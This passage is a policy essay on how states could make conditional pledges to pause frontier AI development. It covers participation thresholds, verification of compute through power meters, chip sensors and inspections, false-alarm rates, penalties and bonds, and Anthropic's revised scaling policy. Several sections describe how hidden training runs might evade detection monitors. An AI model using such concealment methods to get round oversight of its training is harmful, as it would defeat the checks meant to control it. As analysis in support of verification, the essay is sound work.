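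Rewards for early signers work best when nobody knows which state will complete the threshold. If the last state to sign can expect 24 and each of the ten thinks it has an equal chance of being last, holding out is worth 2.4 on average, so a slightly larger reward would make signing early more attractive. Paying that reward to nine states would cost almost as much as paying off one holdout, but the money would go to the governments that cooperated. The reward would not tempt a state that knows it is indispensable, because that state can choose to sign last and expect the full 24.

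A refund bonus of 1 modestly reduces the most the tenth state can demand, from 54 to 45, because each of the other nine then loses 5 instead of 6 if the tenth refuses.

### If the United States and China are both indispensable

Several of these remedies fail if a pause is pointless without both the United States and China. Spare members can't replace either one, and lowering the threshold from two to one would turn the agreement into a unilateral pause. A reward for signing early would have to be worth more than what the recipient hoped to gain by waiting. States could still sign simultaneously, make side payments, and keep the list of required states short.

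Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem* finds that in their model two players always reach an efficient agreement, but three or more may not if they can stay out of the negotiations and free-ride on what the others agree. An earlier draft, *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011), shows how even two players can fail under different rules. In its example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. If they buy a good one together, each gains 8. But one family can refuse to negotiate, wait for the other to buy a cheaper cable alone, and then negotiate access to that. The family that waits gains 10, and the buyer gains only 5.

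That trick works because one family can buy the cable without the other. If neither the United States nor China can make the world safer by pausing alone, neither gains by waiting for the other to pause. The main risk is then that talks fail because each government hides how much it values a joint pause. Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to the United States and 2 to China. To split the 12 equally, the United States must pay China 4. The government that seems less worried about AI gets better terms, so each has a reason to play down its fears, much as Putin did with his remark about fur coats. If both play down their fears too much, they may conclude that there is nothing to agree on.

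They could also mistake a real refusal for a bargaining position. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed a resolution opposing any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or imposed substantial costs on the American economy. According to McLean and Stone, European negotiators treated the resolution as a tactic and assumed that President Clinton could persuade the Senate. He never submitted the protocol for ratification. McLean and Stone also compared many countries' emission targets and found that governments facing more obstacles to ratification at home had not won better terms. An American president who pointed to Senate opposition in talks about AI might therefore win fewer concessions than diplomats commonly suppose.

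The WTO deal suggests what a useful side payment would look like. The EU could give Russia something it wanted without rewriting the climate treaty or paying cash. Lower tariffs might serve the same purpose between Washington and Beijing. Advanced AI chips would be a poor choice because they would help the recipient break out of the pause later.

A pledge can give two states a veto without giving one to every other state. The ten-state pledge could require the United States, China and any five of the other eight, so it could take effect even if three of the eight refused. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect without all 44 states on its list. The order of signing would also matter. If the eight sign first, the United States and China can each demand something from all of them. If the United States and China sign together first, the pledge still needs five more signatures, but one of the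 eight can block it only after three others have refused.

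## Triggering on signatures or on verified compliance

A conditional pledge to pause AI can take effect when the other governments have signed it, or only when inspectors have verified that they have paused. The popular-vote compact has a signature condition, since it takes effect when enough states have laws in force, and so did the Kyoto Protocol. With a signature condition, each government has only the others' word that they will stop training, so an honest government could end up pausing alone. A compliance condition, however, might never be met.

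### Pausing alone or never starting

Suppose all ten states in the original example sign, but only one pauses while the other nine quietly keep training. The honest state gets −3. Before signing, it might believe that the other nine will all pause with probability *q*, and that otherwise none will. Signing is then worth 6*q* − 3(1 − *q*) to it, so it expects to gain by signing only if *q* is above one third.

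A compliance condition removes this risk because no state has to stop before the others have. But if all ten pledges include the condition, every government waits for the other nine, and they all get 0. One state pausing voluntarily wouldn't trigger the other pledges, since each of the remaining nine would still see eight rivals racing. Nine states would have to pause on trust before the tenth was obliged to.

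Staggered conditions would avoid the deadlock. One state could pause unconditionally, another after seeing one pause, another after seeing two, and so on until all ten had stopped. However, the early states would be worse off at first. If inspectors needed two months to confirm each pause, the first state would take six months to break even, and the full pause would take 18 months to arrive.

### Two outcomes that satisfy every pledge

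The deadlock can come from the terms of the pledges as well as from states' nerves. Suppose each of ten states pledges to pause if the other nine are all pausing, and to race otherwise. Every state keeps its pledge if all ten pause, but also if all ten race. Any mixture would break the pledges, because a pausing state would see another state racing and have to resume. The pledges therefore allow only two of the 1,024 possible combinations, and they give no reason to expect all ten to pause rather than race.

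*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out the same ambiguity in the two-player prisoner's dilemma and shows that some other promises have no consistent outcome at all. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Heitzig's schedules avoid such contradictions, but several outcomes can still satisfy them, so they need the rule that selects the largest.

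*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes how national laws could apply that rule. Country A passes a law offering to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to ten. Countries B, C and D each pass a law offering to cut eight if the world cuts at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34 and meet every condition, so they become binding at once, without a treaty. Zero cuts would also meet every condition, but the laws commit each country to the larger cuts.

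This works because the calculation uses the countries' laws rather than their behaviour, so it can start from the largest possible cuts. If governments respond to one another's behaviour instead, they are all racing on the day they sign, so each sees nobody pausing and carries on. The largest-outcome rule should therefore be paired with a signature condition. The rule provides no check on whether countries obey their laws. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, but they accept that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and sanctions.

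### Commitments that refer to one another

Game theorists have found several ways to make "I will if you will" precise. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a computer program that chooses a move and can read the other player's program as text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, so both cooperate. A player who submits a different program ends up worse off because the other player's program defects, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the players meet only once.

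If all ten states submitted such a program, any state that switched to a different one would lose the whole pause, as under the all-ten pledge. Comparing programs is not circular, because the text of each program exists before any state acts.

Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure no matter what the others did. In the ten-state example, a state can always secure 0 by racing. So one equilibrium has seven states pausing and getting 3 each while three race and get 7 each, and another has all ten racing. Readable commitments make a full pause possible, but the states still have to agree on which programs to submit.

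Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds an irrelevant comment to one copy of a program, after which the other copy defects against it. The popular-vote compact avoids this problem by counting laws "in substantially the same form", though someone may eventually have to decide how much variation that allows.

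Kalai and colleagues extend the idea to commitments of any kind. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably. Each lawyer responds to the other's type, which is known in advance, rather than to the other's moves. Kalai and colleagues apply this rule to all commitments, which may depend on the other side's commitment but not on the action that results from it. Under this rule, a state could pledge "I pause if you have enacted this law" but not "I pause if you pause." Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, suitable commitments can sustain every outcome that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves, even if each player is free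 not to commit.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way to make one side's action depend on the other's. Their program, FairBot, reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as with the pledges, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they will cooperate. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

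If a proof existed that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so both would in fact cooperate. Anyone can prove this conditional by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. The two programs don't have to be identical or even use the same programming language, and no opponent can trick FairBot into cooperating alone.

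Barasz and colleagues prefer a stricter program, PrudentBot, which also cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against opponents that cooperate unconditionally. A government that reasoned like PrudentBot would keep racing against a rival that had already paused permanently. This is a reason to make a pause conditional, at least if the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### What these results assume

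All three results assume that each side can read what will determine the other's behaviour. Tennenholtz's programs run exactly as written. Barasz and colleagues' programs can read each other's complete source code and rely on a proof system that never proves anything false. The divorce lawyers know each other's types and can't change them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such models could apply to institutions that are transparent to one another. Governments are only partly transparent. China can read an American statute, but whether American companies stop training also depends on whether officials enforce it. Courts may block the statute, and the president may have secret programmes that it doesn't cover. Americans reading a Chinese regulation face at least as much uncertainty.

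The theorems show that pledges can refer to one another without circularity, provided they refer to each other's text, but they can't show that a government will do what its text requires. For that, the other governments need evidence of its conduct. A workable pledge has to depend on both the text of the other pledges and evidence of compliance, without bringing back the deadlock.

### How the Iran nuclear deal started in stages

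The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran separated the date on which the parties were committed from the date on which the main benefits began. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and six powers and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*, the negotiators finished on 14 July 2015, Adoption Day followed on 18 October (90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal), and Implementation Day came on 16 January 2016.

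The deal took effect on Adoption Day, but the sanctions stayed in place. Under the implementation plan, *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU would adopt a regulation before Implementation Day ending its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, and the United States would issue waivers. Both would take effect only on Implementation Day, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had verified that Iran had taken a list of steps and, simultaneously, the other parties lifted their sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) likewise ended earlier UN sanctions resolutions on receipt of the IAEA's report, so no government had to vote again.

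The steps were mostly things that inspectors could count, weigh or look at. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at its main enrichment plant and no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and that it had removed the core vessel from its reactor at Arak and filled the openings with concrete. In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini described the IAEA's report as "essentially an item-by-item checklist" and thought it left several questions unanswered. The checklist was still enough to start the sanctions relief because the parties had agreed on its items beforehand.

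The order of events broke the deadlock. Iran acted first, but by then the other side had prepared its legal acts for lifting sanctions, which reduced the danger that Iran would dismantle equipment and get nothing in return. The other side gave up little before it had evidence that Iran had acted, and it kept the power to reimpose sanctions. To prevent an indefinite wait at a later stage, the deal also scheduled further relief for eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

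An AI pause is more symmetrical, because the United States and China would both give up the same thing and neither would want to stop first. They could still divide the pledge into preparations and the pause itself. After signing, each would declare its data centres, admit inspectors and let them install monitoring equipment. Once inspectors had confirmed that both countries had completed every step, both would stop training on the same day. The compliance condition would apply to the preparations, so neither government would have to wait for the other to pause.

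Suppose the preparations reduce each state's payoff by 0.5 in the ten-state example, whether or not a pause follows. If *q* is the probability that all the others complete theirs, and the pause holds once it begins, the expected payoff from taking part is 6*q* − 0.5. A government then gains by taking part if it thinks the chance of success is above about 8 percent, compared with 33 percent when it has to pause on the strength of signatures. This result depends heavily on the pause holding, which the preparations make more likely because inspectors are already in place.

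### What inspectors could check in AI now

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of frontier companies, states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of those tools now exist in early form, but few are in regular use.

| Evidence | Status in early December 2026 | What it could show |
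|---|---|---|
| Companies' own screening of AI use | In use | Prohibited uses, to the company itself |
| External auditors | Companies have agreed to hire them | Whether a company follows its safety controls |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has committed to them | What a company is training, and how |
| Video inspection of data centres | Relatively established method | Whether declared chips are where they should be |
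| Current sensor on a chip | Tested on one chip | Training hidden among permitted work |
| Power meter on a data centre | Tested in simulation | A large training run at a known site |
| Public accounts of computing use | Proposed | How much computing goes into improving AI |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a pledge that took effect only after they reported could be delayed indefinitely. Embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, would also see training in progress. But the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and the US government would be unlikely to trust those chosen by a Chinese one, so a pledge between the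 two states would need evaluators that both trusted.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home (Scher 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*), so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Because smaller sites are harder to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards, as the MIRI draft would. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips, so inspectors could plausibly record every new chip, though they would still have to find those already sold.

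For chips at known addresses, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections and walkthroughs directed by an auditor as relatively established. A newer method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a practice borrowed from the IAEA, in which inspectors check a building's design for hidden rooms. It also notes that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes inspections less reliable and whistleblowers more valuable.

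Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it is answering users' questions or training a new model. Many AI companies already screen their own systems for prohibited uses, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that they could easily add AI research to the list. It would be much harder for a company to prove to outsiders that it was screening everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on processors that both sides trust.

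Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log their workloads and publish the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. In their example, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent. An error of 6 percent wouldn't hide a cut that large, but it might hide a small one.

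Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips may be the closest equivalent to Iran filling its Arak reactor core with concrete. Large training runs need far more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does. Scher explains that slow links between groups could therefore leave existing services running while making a large training run very inefficient. Inspectors could check the links before the pause began, much as the IAEA checked pipes and centrifuges. Scher calls the research early-stage, and the method would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

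These methods are still too immature to support a pause by themselves. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verifying that a data centre is shut down is easier than verifying what a running one is doing, but a shutdown also ends services that people already use. If that raised the loss from pausing in the ten-state example from 4 to 11, even a full pause would leave every state worse off. Better verification could therefore reduce the loss from pausing as well as make a pause more trustworthy.

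### How strict the evidence should be

Any monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that no published study had measured false alarms in detecting training from power use. Two studies have since done so, and their figures show how easily a badly written condition could prevent a pause from starting.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is an excellent result for a laboratory test, but it would create a problem if a pledge took effect only after 30 days without an alarm. At the test's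 false alarm rate, one chip would produce about 82 false alarms in that period, and 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, 10,000 chips would produce about 270 a day, and the pause would never begin.

Monitoring whole buildings produces fewer alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter outside a data centre. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the meter detected at least 96 percent of runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a whole day, it detected 87 percent of runs even with the most effective concealment they tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

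Suppose states agree to a 30-day trial halt at 100 declared data centres, and the longer pause becomes binding only if the trial succeeds. Each site has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each day. One operator secretly trains for three days, with an 87 percent chance of being caught each day. If the days are independent, the outcome depends heavily on how many alarms at one site it takes to fail the trial.

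| Alarms at one site that fail the trial | Chance that an honest trial succeeds | Chance that the cheating site escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 96% | 5% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

The strictest rule would catch almost every cheat, but it would also stop 19 out of 20 honest trials. If the states waited for 30 consecutive days without an alarm, it would take about 200 days on average. Requiring two alarms works far better. The calculation probably overstates how well the meter would work, because real data centres may be messier than simulated ones and a method of concealment that works one day may also work the next. If the method either always worked or never did, the cheating site would escape at least 13 percent of the time under every rule.

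A lack of alarms can also mean the monitor is broken. When Kimpson gave the monitor a badly assembled set of baseline recordings, it missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on the permitted work in the test. A trial that relied on it would have succeeded because the monitor was broken. Inspectors can guard against some such failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the broken one flagged 0.17 percent.

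A meter at a declared site would not detect training at an undeclared one. If the condition were "nobody is training anywhere", a reluctant government could always say that the others hadn't proved it. A condition that inspectors can confirm would list the declared sites, the tests at each and the searches for hidden ones. It would also allow for some risk that inspectors had missed a small site.

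If a single alarm could end the trial, a reluctant government could also end it by setting off an alarm at one of its own sites. Kimpson and colleagues note that other computing work with a similar rhythm can trip the meter, so the government might even set one off by accident. It would be safer if an alarm triggered an inspection of the site within a fixed number of days, and the trial failed only if inspectors found training or couldn't get in. With 100 sites and the simulated meter, inspectors would face about three false alarms a month, which a modest team could handle.

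## What makes a conditional pledge credible

Inspectors can show that a state has broken a pause, but the risk of being caught deters a government only if it would lose something as a result. In the ten-state example, a government gains 3 by leaving a full pause, so a pledge gives it a reason to stay only if the penalty for leaving, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is greater than 3. Game theorists call a pledge with no penalty "cheap talk", though such pledges sometimes help.

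### When costless statements help

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis of cheap talk in 1982. In their model, one party knows a fact and makes a statement about it, and the other then decides what to do. Suppose a government knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and its rival wants to match its own restraint to the danger. If the first government wants slightly more restraint than the rival would choose if it knew the danger, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the rival will discount the warning. In Crawford and Sobel's main example, where losses grow with the square of the error, a government that wanted 0.1 more restraint could convey only whether the danger was above or below 0.3. If it wanted more than 0.25 extra, the rival would learn nothing.

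Talk is more informative when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996) discuss two tests for statements about the speaker's own plans, such as a promise to pause. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once others believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want others to believe it only when it was true.

| Game | Would a state want to keep its promise once others believed it? | Would a state that planned to race want others to believe it? |
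|---|---|---|
| Original ten-state example | No, cheating gets it 9 and pausing 6 | Yes, it would get 9 instead of 0 |
| Two-player assurance game in *Against racing to AGI* | Yes, pausing gets it 5 and racing 3 | Usually, it would get 3 instead of 0 to 3 |
| Ten states, no safety unless all ten pause | Yes, pausing gets it 6 and racing 0 | No, it would get 0 either way |

Talk works best in the last game, where a government that plans to race has nothing to gain by lying about it. In practice, a government that raced while others paused would probably also gain power over them, which would give it a reason to lie.

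The middle row illustrates an objection that Robert Aumann raised in 1990. In his game, two players each choose between a risky action and a safe one. Each gets 9 if both take the risk and 7 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to play safe still wants the other to take the risk, because 8 is better than 7. That player will therefore promise to take the risk, just as an honest player would, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. Likewise, a government that privately intends to race would promise to pause.

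Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but still expected talk to help a good deal. Gary Charness tested the argument in the laboratory in 2000 and found that announcements usually led players to the better outcome if they made them before choosing, but worked less well when the speaker had already chosen. People seem to be less suspicious than Aumann's argument requires, at least when the stakes are small. The result suggests that governments should exchange promises before they decide on their next big training runs.

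None of this helps in the original ten-state example, where cheating pays even if everyone else keeps their word.

### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty a pledge needs depends on how accurately inspectors detect cheating. Because they may also accuse an honest state by mistake, the penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating raises a state's chance of being punished.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty needed with no false accusations | Penalty needed if 5% of honest states face one | Honest state's expected loss in that case |
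|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 3 |

If inspections are poor, a penalty large enough to deter cheating would eliminate half of what an honest state gains from the pause. Governments could reasonably refuse such terms, so raising the penalty is a bad substitute for better inspections.

The figure of 3 is also based on the assumption that cheating brings a modest advantage. If a secret training programme could give a state military dominance, the temptation to cheat would be far greater, and so would the penalty needed to offset it.

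### Costs that change incentives and costs that don't

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a promise of that more difficult kind. They ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first. The United States would still build the AI, so this is not a promise to pause, but it too would have to hold when breaking it became attractive.

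Costly signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost. Two types, sunk costs and tied hands, come from the political scientist James Fearon's 1997 work on international crises.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
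| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on mobilizing troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Assets in escrow |

Sunk costs don't make a pledge to pause more credible in the ten-state example. Suppose a government gives up 2 units before signing the all-ten pledge, perhaps by cancelling a training run. It now gets 4 by pausing and 7 by cheating, so it still gains 3 by cheating. The sacrifice also doesn't prove that the government is honest. An honest government would give up anything less than 6 to get the other nine to pause, but a cheat would give up anything less than 9, so it could copy any sacrifice an honest government would make. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about dominance: an aggressive state has more to gain from appearing restrained than a restrained one does. Sunk costs can work in a crisis because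 a state wants to show how much it cares about the dispute, and the state that cares most will give up the most to win.

The exception is a step that mainly makes racing more expensive. A government that dismantled its largest training clusters would lose little by keeping its promise, but it would have to rebuild them to cheat. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for the extreme version, a step that makes the forbidden action very difficult or impossible. They doubt that anyone can yet provide one for AI systems, partly because developers can't reliably control their models and partly because outsiders would struggle to confirm that no secret systems existed.

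Some people want the United States to pause first as a signal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win. Such a pause would be good evidence that Americans care about the danger. It would be weaker evidence that the offer isn't a trick, since a country might accept a few months' delay just to get a rival to stop for years.

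Tying hands works in Patell and Guest's model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Both restrained and aggressive governments then make the promise and keep it. The promise doesn't reveal which kind of government made it, but it is still credible because the penalty leaves neither kind with a reason to break it.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. A penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which new leaders take over or the same leaders want different things once they have overwhelming power. They conclude that if adversaries are certain that the United States alone will gain such power and would want to use it against them, reassuring them would take extensive policy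 work and technical breakthroughs. If adversaries doubt both points, which is more realistic, more modest measures might be enough to keep them from attacking.

While a pause holds, no state has yet gained overwhelming power, so the others can still punish one that cheats. But they have to catch it early, because they may be unable to punish a state that has already built far more powerful AI than its rivals have.

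### Bonds

A bond, or escrow, is the most direct way to create a penalty. Each state hands assets to a third party and gets them back if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising types of signal, because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments caring about a broken promise. It has at least three difficulties:

- **When to return the assets.** A state could wait until it had them back and then break its word. This is easier to solve for a pause, because the bond can last as long as the pause does.
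- **How much to demand.** A bond that is politically acceptable now may be too small to matter later. Patell and Guest suggest that it could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
- **Whether the state could simply take the assets back.** A country strong enough to dominate its rivals could probably also raid the escrow. The holder might therefore need to be ready to destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach.

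Their most interesting candidate is computing power. A state would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. This would suit a pause particularly well, because losing the chips would both punish the state and take away its means of cheating. But the United States and China would have to agree on a host that neither could pressure, and there may be no such country. Patell and Guest themselves think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

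It also matters who gets a forfeited bond. If the money goes to the other signatories, each of them gains from accusing its neighbours.

Governments can seize assets held abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia kept fighting. Nobody had told Russia beforehand exactly what it would lose, so this was not a fair test of a bond, but it suggests that a government can accept a very large financial loss when it thinks its security is at stake.

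### Laws and voters

A domestic law can penalize the companies that do the training, with fines or prison sentences for their executives. Legislators can also write it to take effect automatically once a condition is met, as the popular-vote compact would. The compact has never taken effect, but other laws with such triggers have. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, thirteen states already had laws that would ban most abortions if that happened. About two months later, ten of these bans were in force and courts had blocked the other three. These laws depended on a court ruling rather than on other states' actions, but they show that a law can take effect years after it passes without another vote.

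Such a law restrains companies better than it restrains the government that passed it. In the United States, repeal normally takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature, so other countries would have warning. But the government could stop enforcing the law much more quietly. In China, the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts, so a statute would constrain the government less.

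Voters can also punish leaders who break a pledge. Audience costs are what leaders lose, at home or abroad, when they break a public commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, but they cite a survey experiment in which audience costs made assurances credible. They suggest that giving Congress more say over the use of force could raise these costs, because a president who acted without Congress would face open opposition.

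Breaking a pause might anger voters more than breaking most promises to foreign rivals, because many voters would have wanted the pause for their own safety. But a government that resumed training would probably say the other side had cheated first, and voters would have trouble checking that claim.

### Duties before a treaty takes effect

Signing a treaty creates some obligations before the treaty takes effect. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it won't join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty takes effect, as long as that isn't unduly delayed. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States isn't, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

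A state can easily end the duty that comes with signing a treaty. In December 2000, under President Clinton, the United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In May 2002, the Bush administration told the United Nations in a short letter that the United States did not intend to become a party.

It isn't obvious what the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose would forbid under a conditional pause treaty. States may keep training until the condition is met, so ordinary training can't violate the duty. Rushing to finish an enormous training run the week before the pause began might well violate it, and hiding chips from future inspectors almost certainly would. Drafters would be wise to list such acts in the treaty so that governments don't have to argue about them. They could also include a standstill clause that caps training runs at their current size from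 the day of signature, although governments would then lose something by signing even if the pause never began.

No court could easily settle a dispute over such a treaty. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either, so the treaty would need its own clause on settling disputes. Treaty law mostly raises the penalty for a breach indirectly, by making the breach easier to identify and giving other governments lawful grounds to respond.

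### Twenty thousand promises to move

The Free State Project was a large assurance contract with no penalty for breaking the pledge. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a political science graduate student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to a single small state and change its politics. Those who signed promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. They voted for New Hampshire in 2003, and the 20,000th person signed in February 2016.

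Nearly 2,000 people had moved by then without waiting for the others. By May 2022, more than a year after the five years had ended, the project counted about 6,200 movers, or 31 percent of the number who had promised. At most about a quarter of those who had waited for the condition to be met kept their promise.

Many people had signed the pledge years earlier, when they had different jobs and fewer children, and those who stayed faced no penalty. The pledge still led several thousand people to move across the country, and some won seats in the state legislature. But at that rate, getting 20,000 people to move would have taken around 65,000 signatures. Extra signatures can't make up for unreliable governments in a pledge to pause AI, because no other country could take the place of the United States or China.

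### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause before it had to keep it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. This risk condition had an exception, which Williams and Freund call an escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

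The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
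|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
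| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If a capable competitor carries on without adequate safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic softened this slightly in April. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves it free not to pause.

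The appendix is closer to a participation condition than anything in the essays of Anthropic's chief executive. If every rival verifiably paused before building a highly capable model, Anthropic would seem to be in the first situation and would have to delay until it could show that its own model was safe. But a model counts as "highly capable" only if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough.

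Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could not establish whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could have forced it to pause.

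Critics objected less to the reasoning than to how the company had described the earlier promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was honest to admit the change in advance, but still considered the change a breach of a promise that people had relied on, and wrote: "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Williams and Freund also disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first. They became more positive about the new policy partly because of its public risk reports, and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

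The critics are right about the earlier wording, but the company is also right that it would have had good reason to break its promise. In the ten-state example, a state gains 3 by breaking its promise however many others pause, so a participation condition makes the promise worth signing but no easier to keep. Outside the example, the condition probably also makes the promise easier to keep, because pausing should cost less once rivals have paused. If the cost fell from 4 to 2, the gain from cheating would drop from 3 to 1, and a penalty one-third as large would be enough to prevent it.

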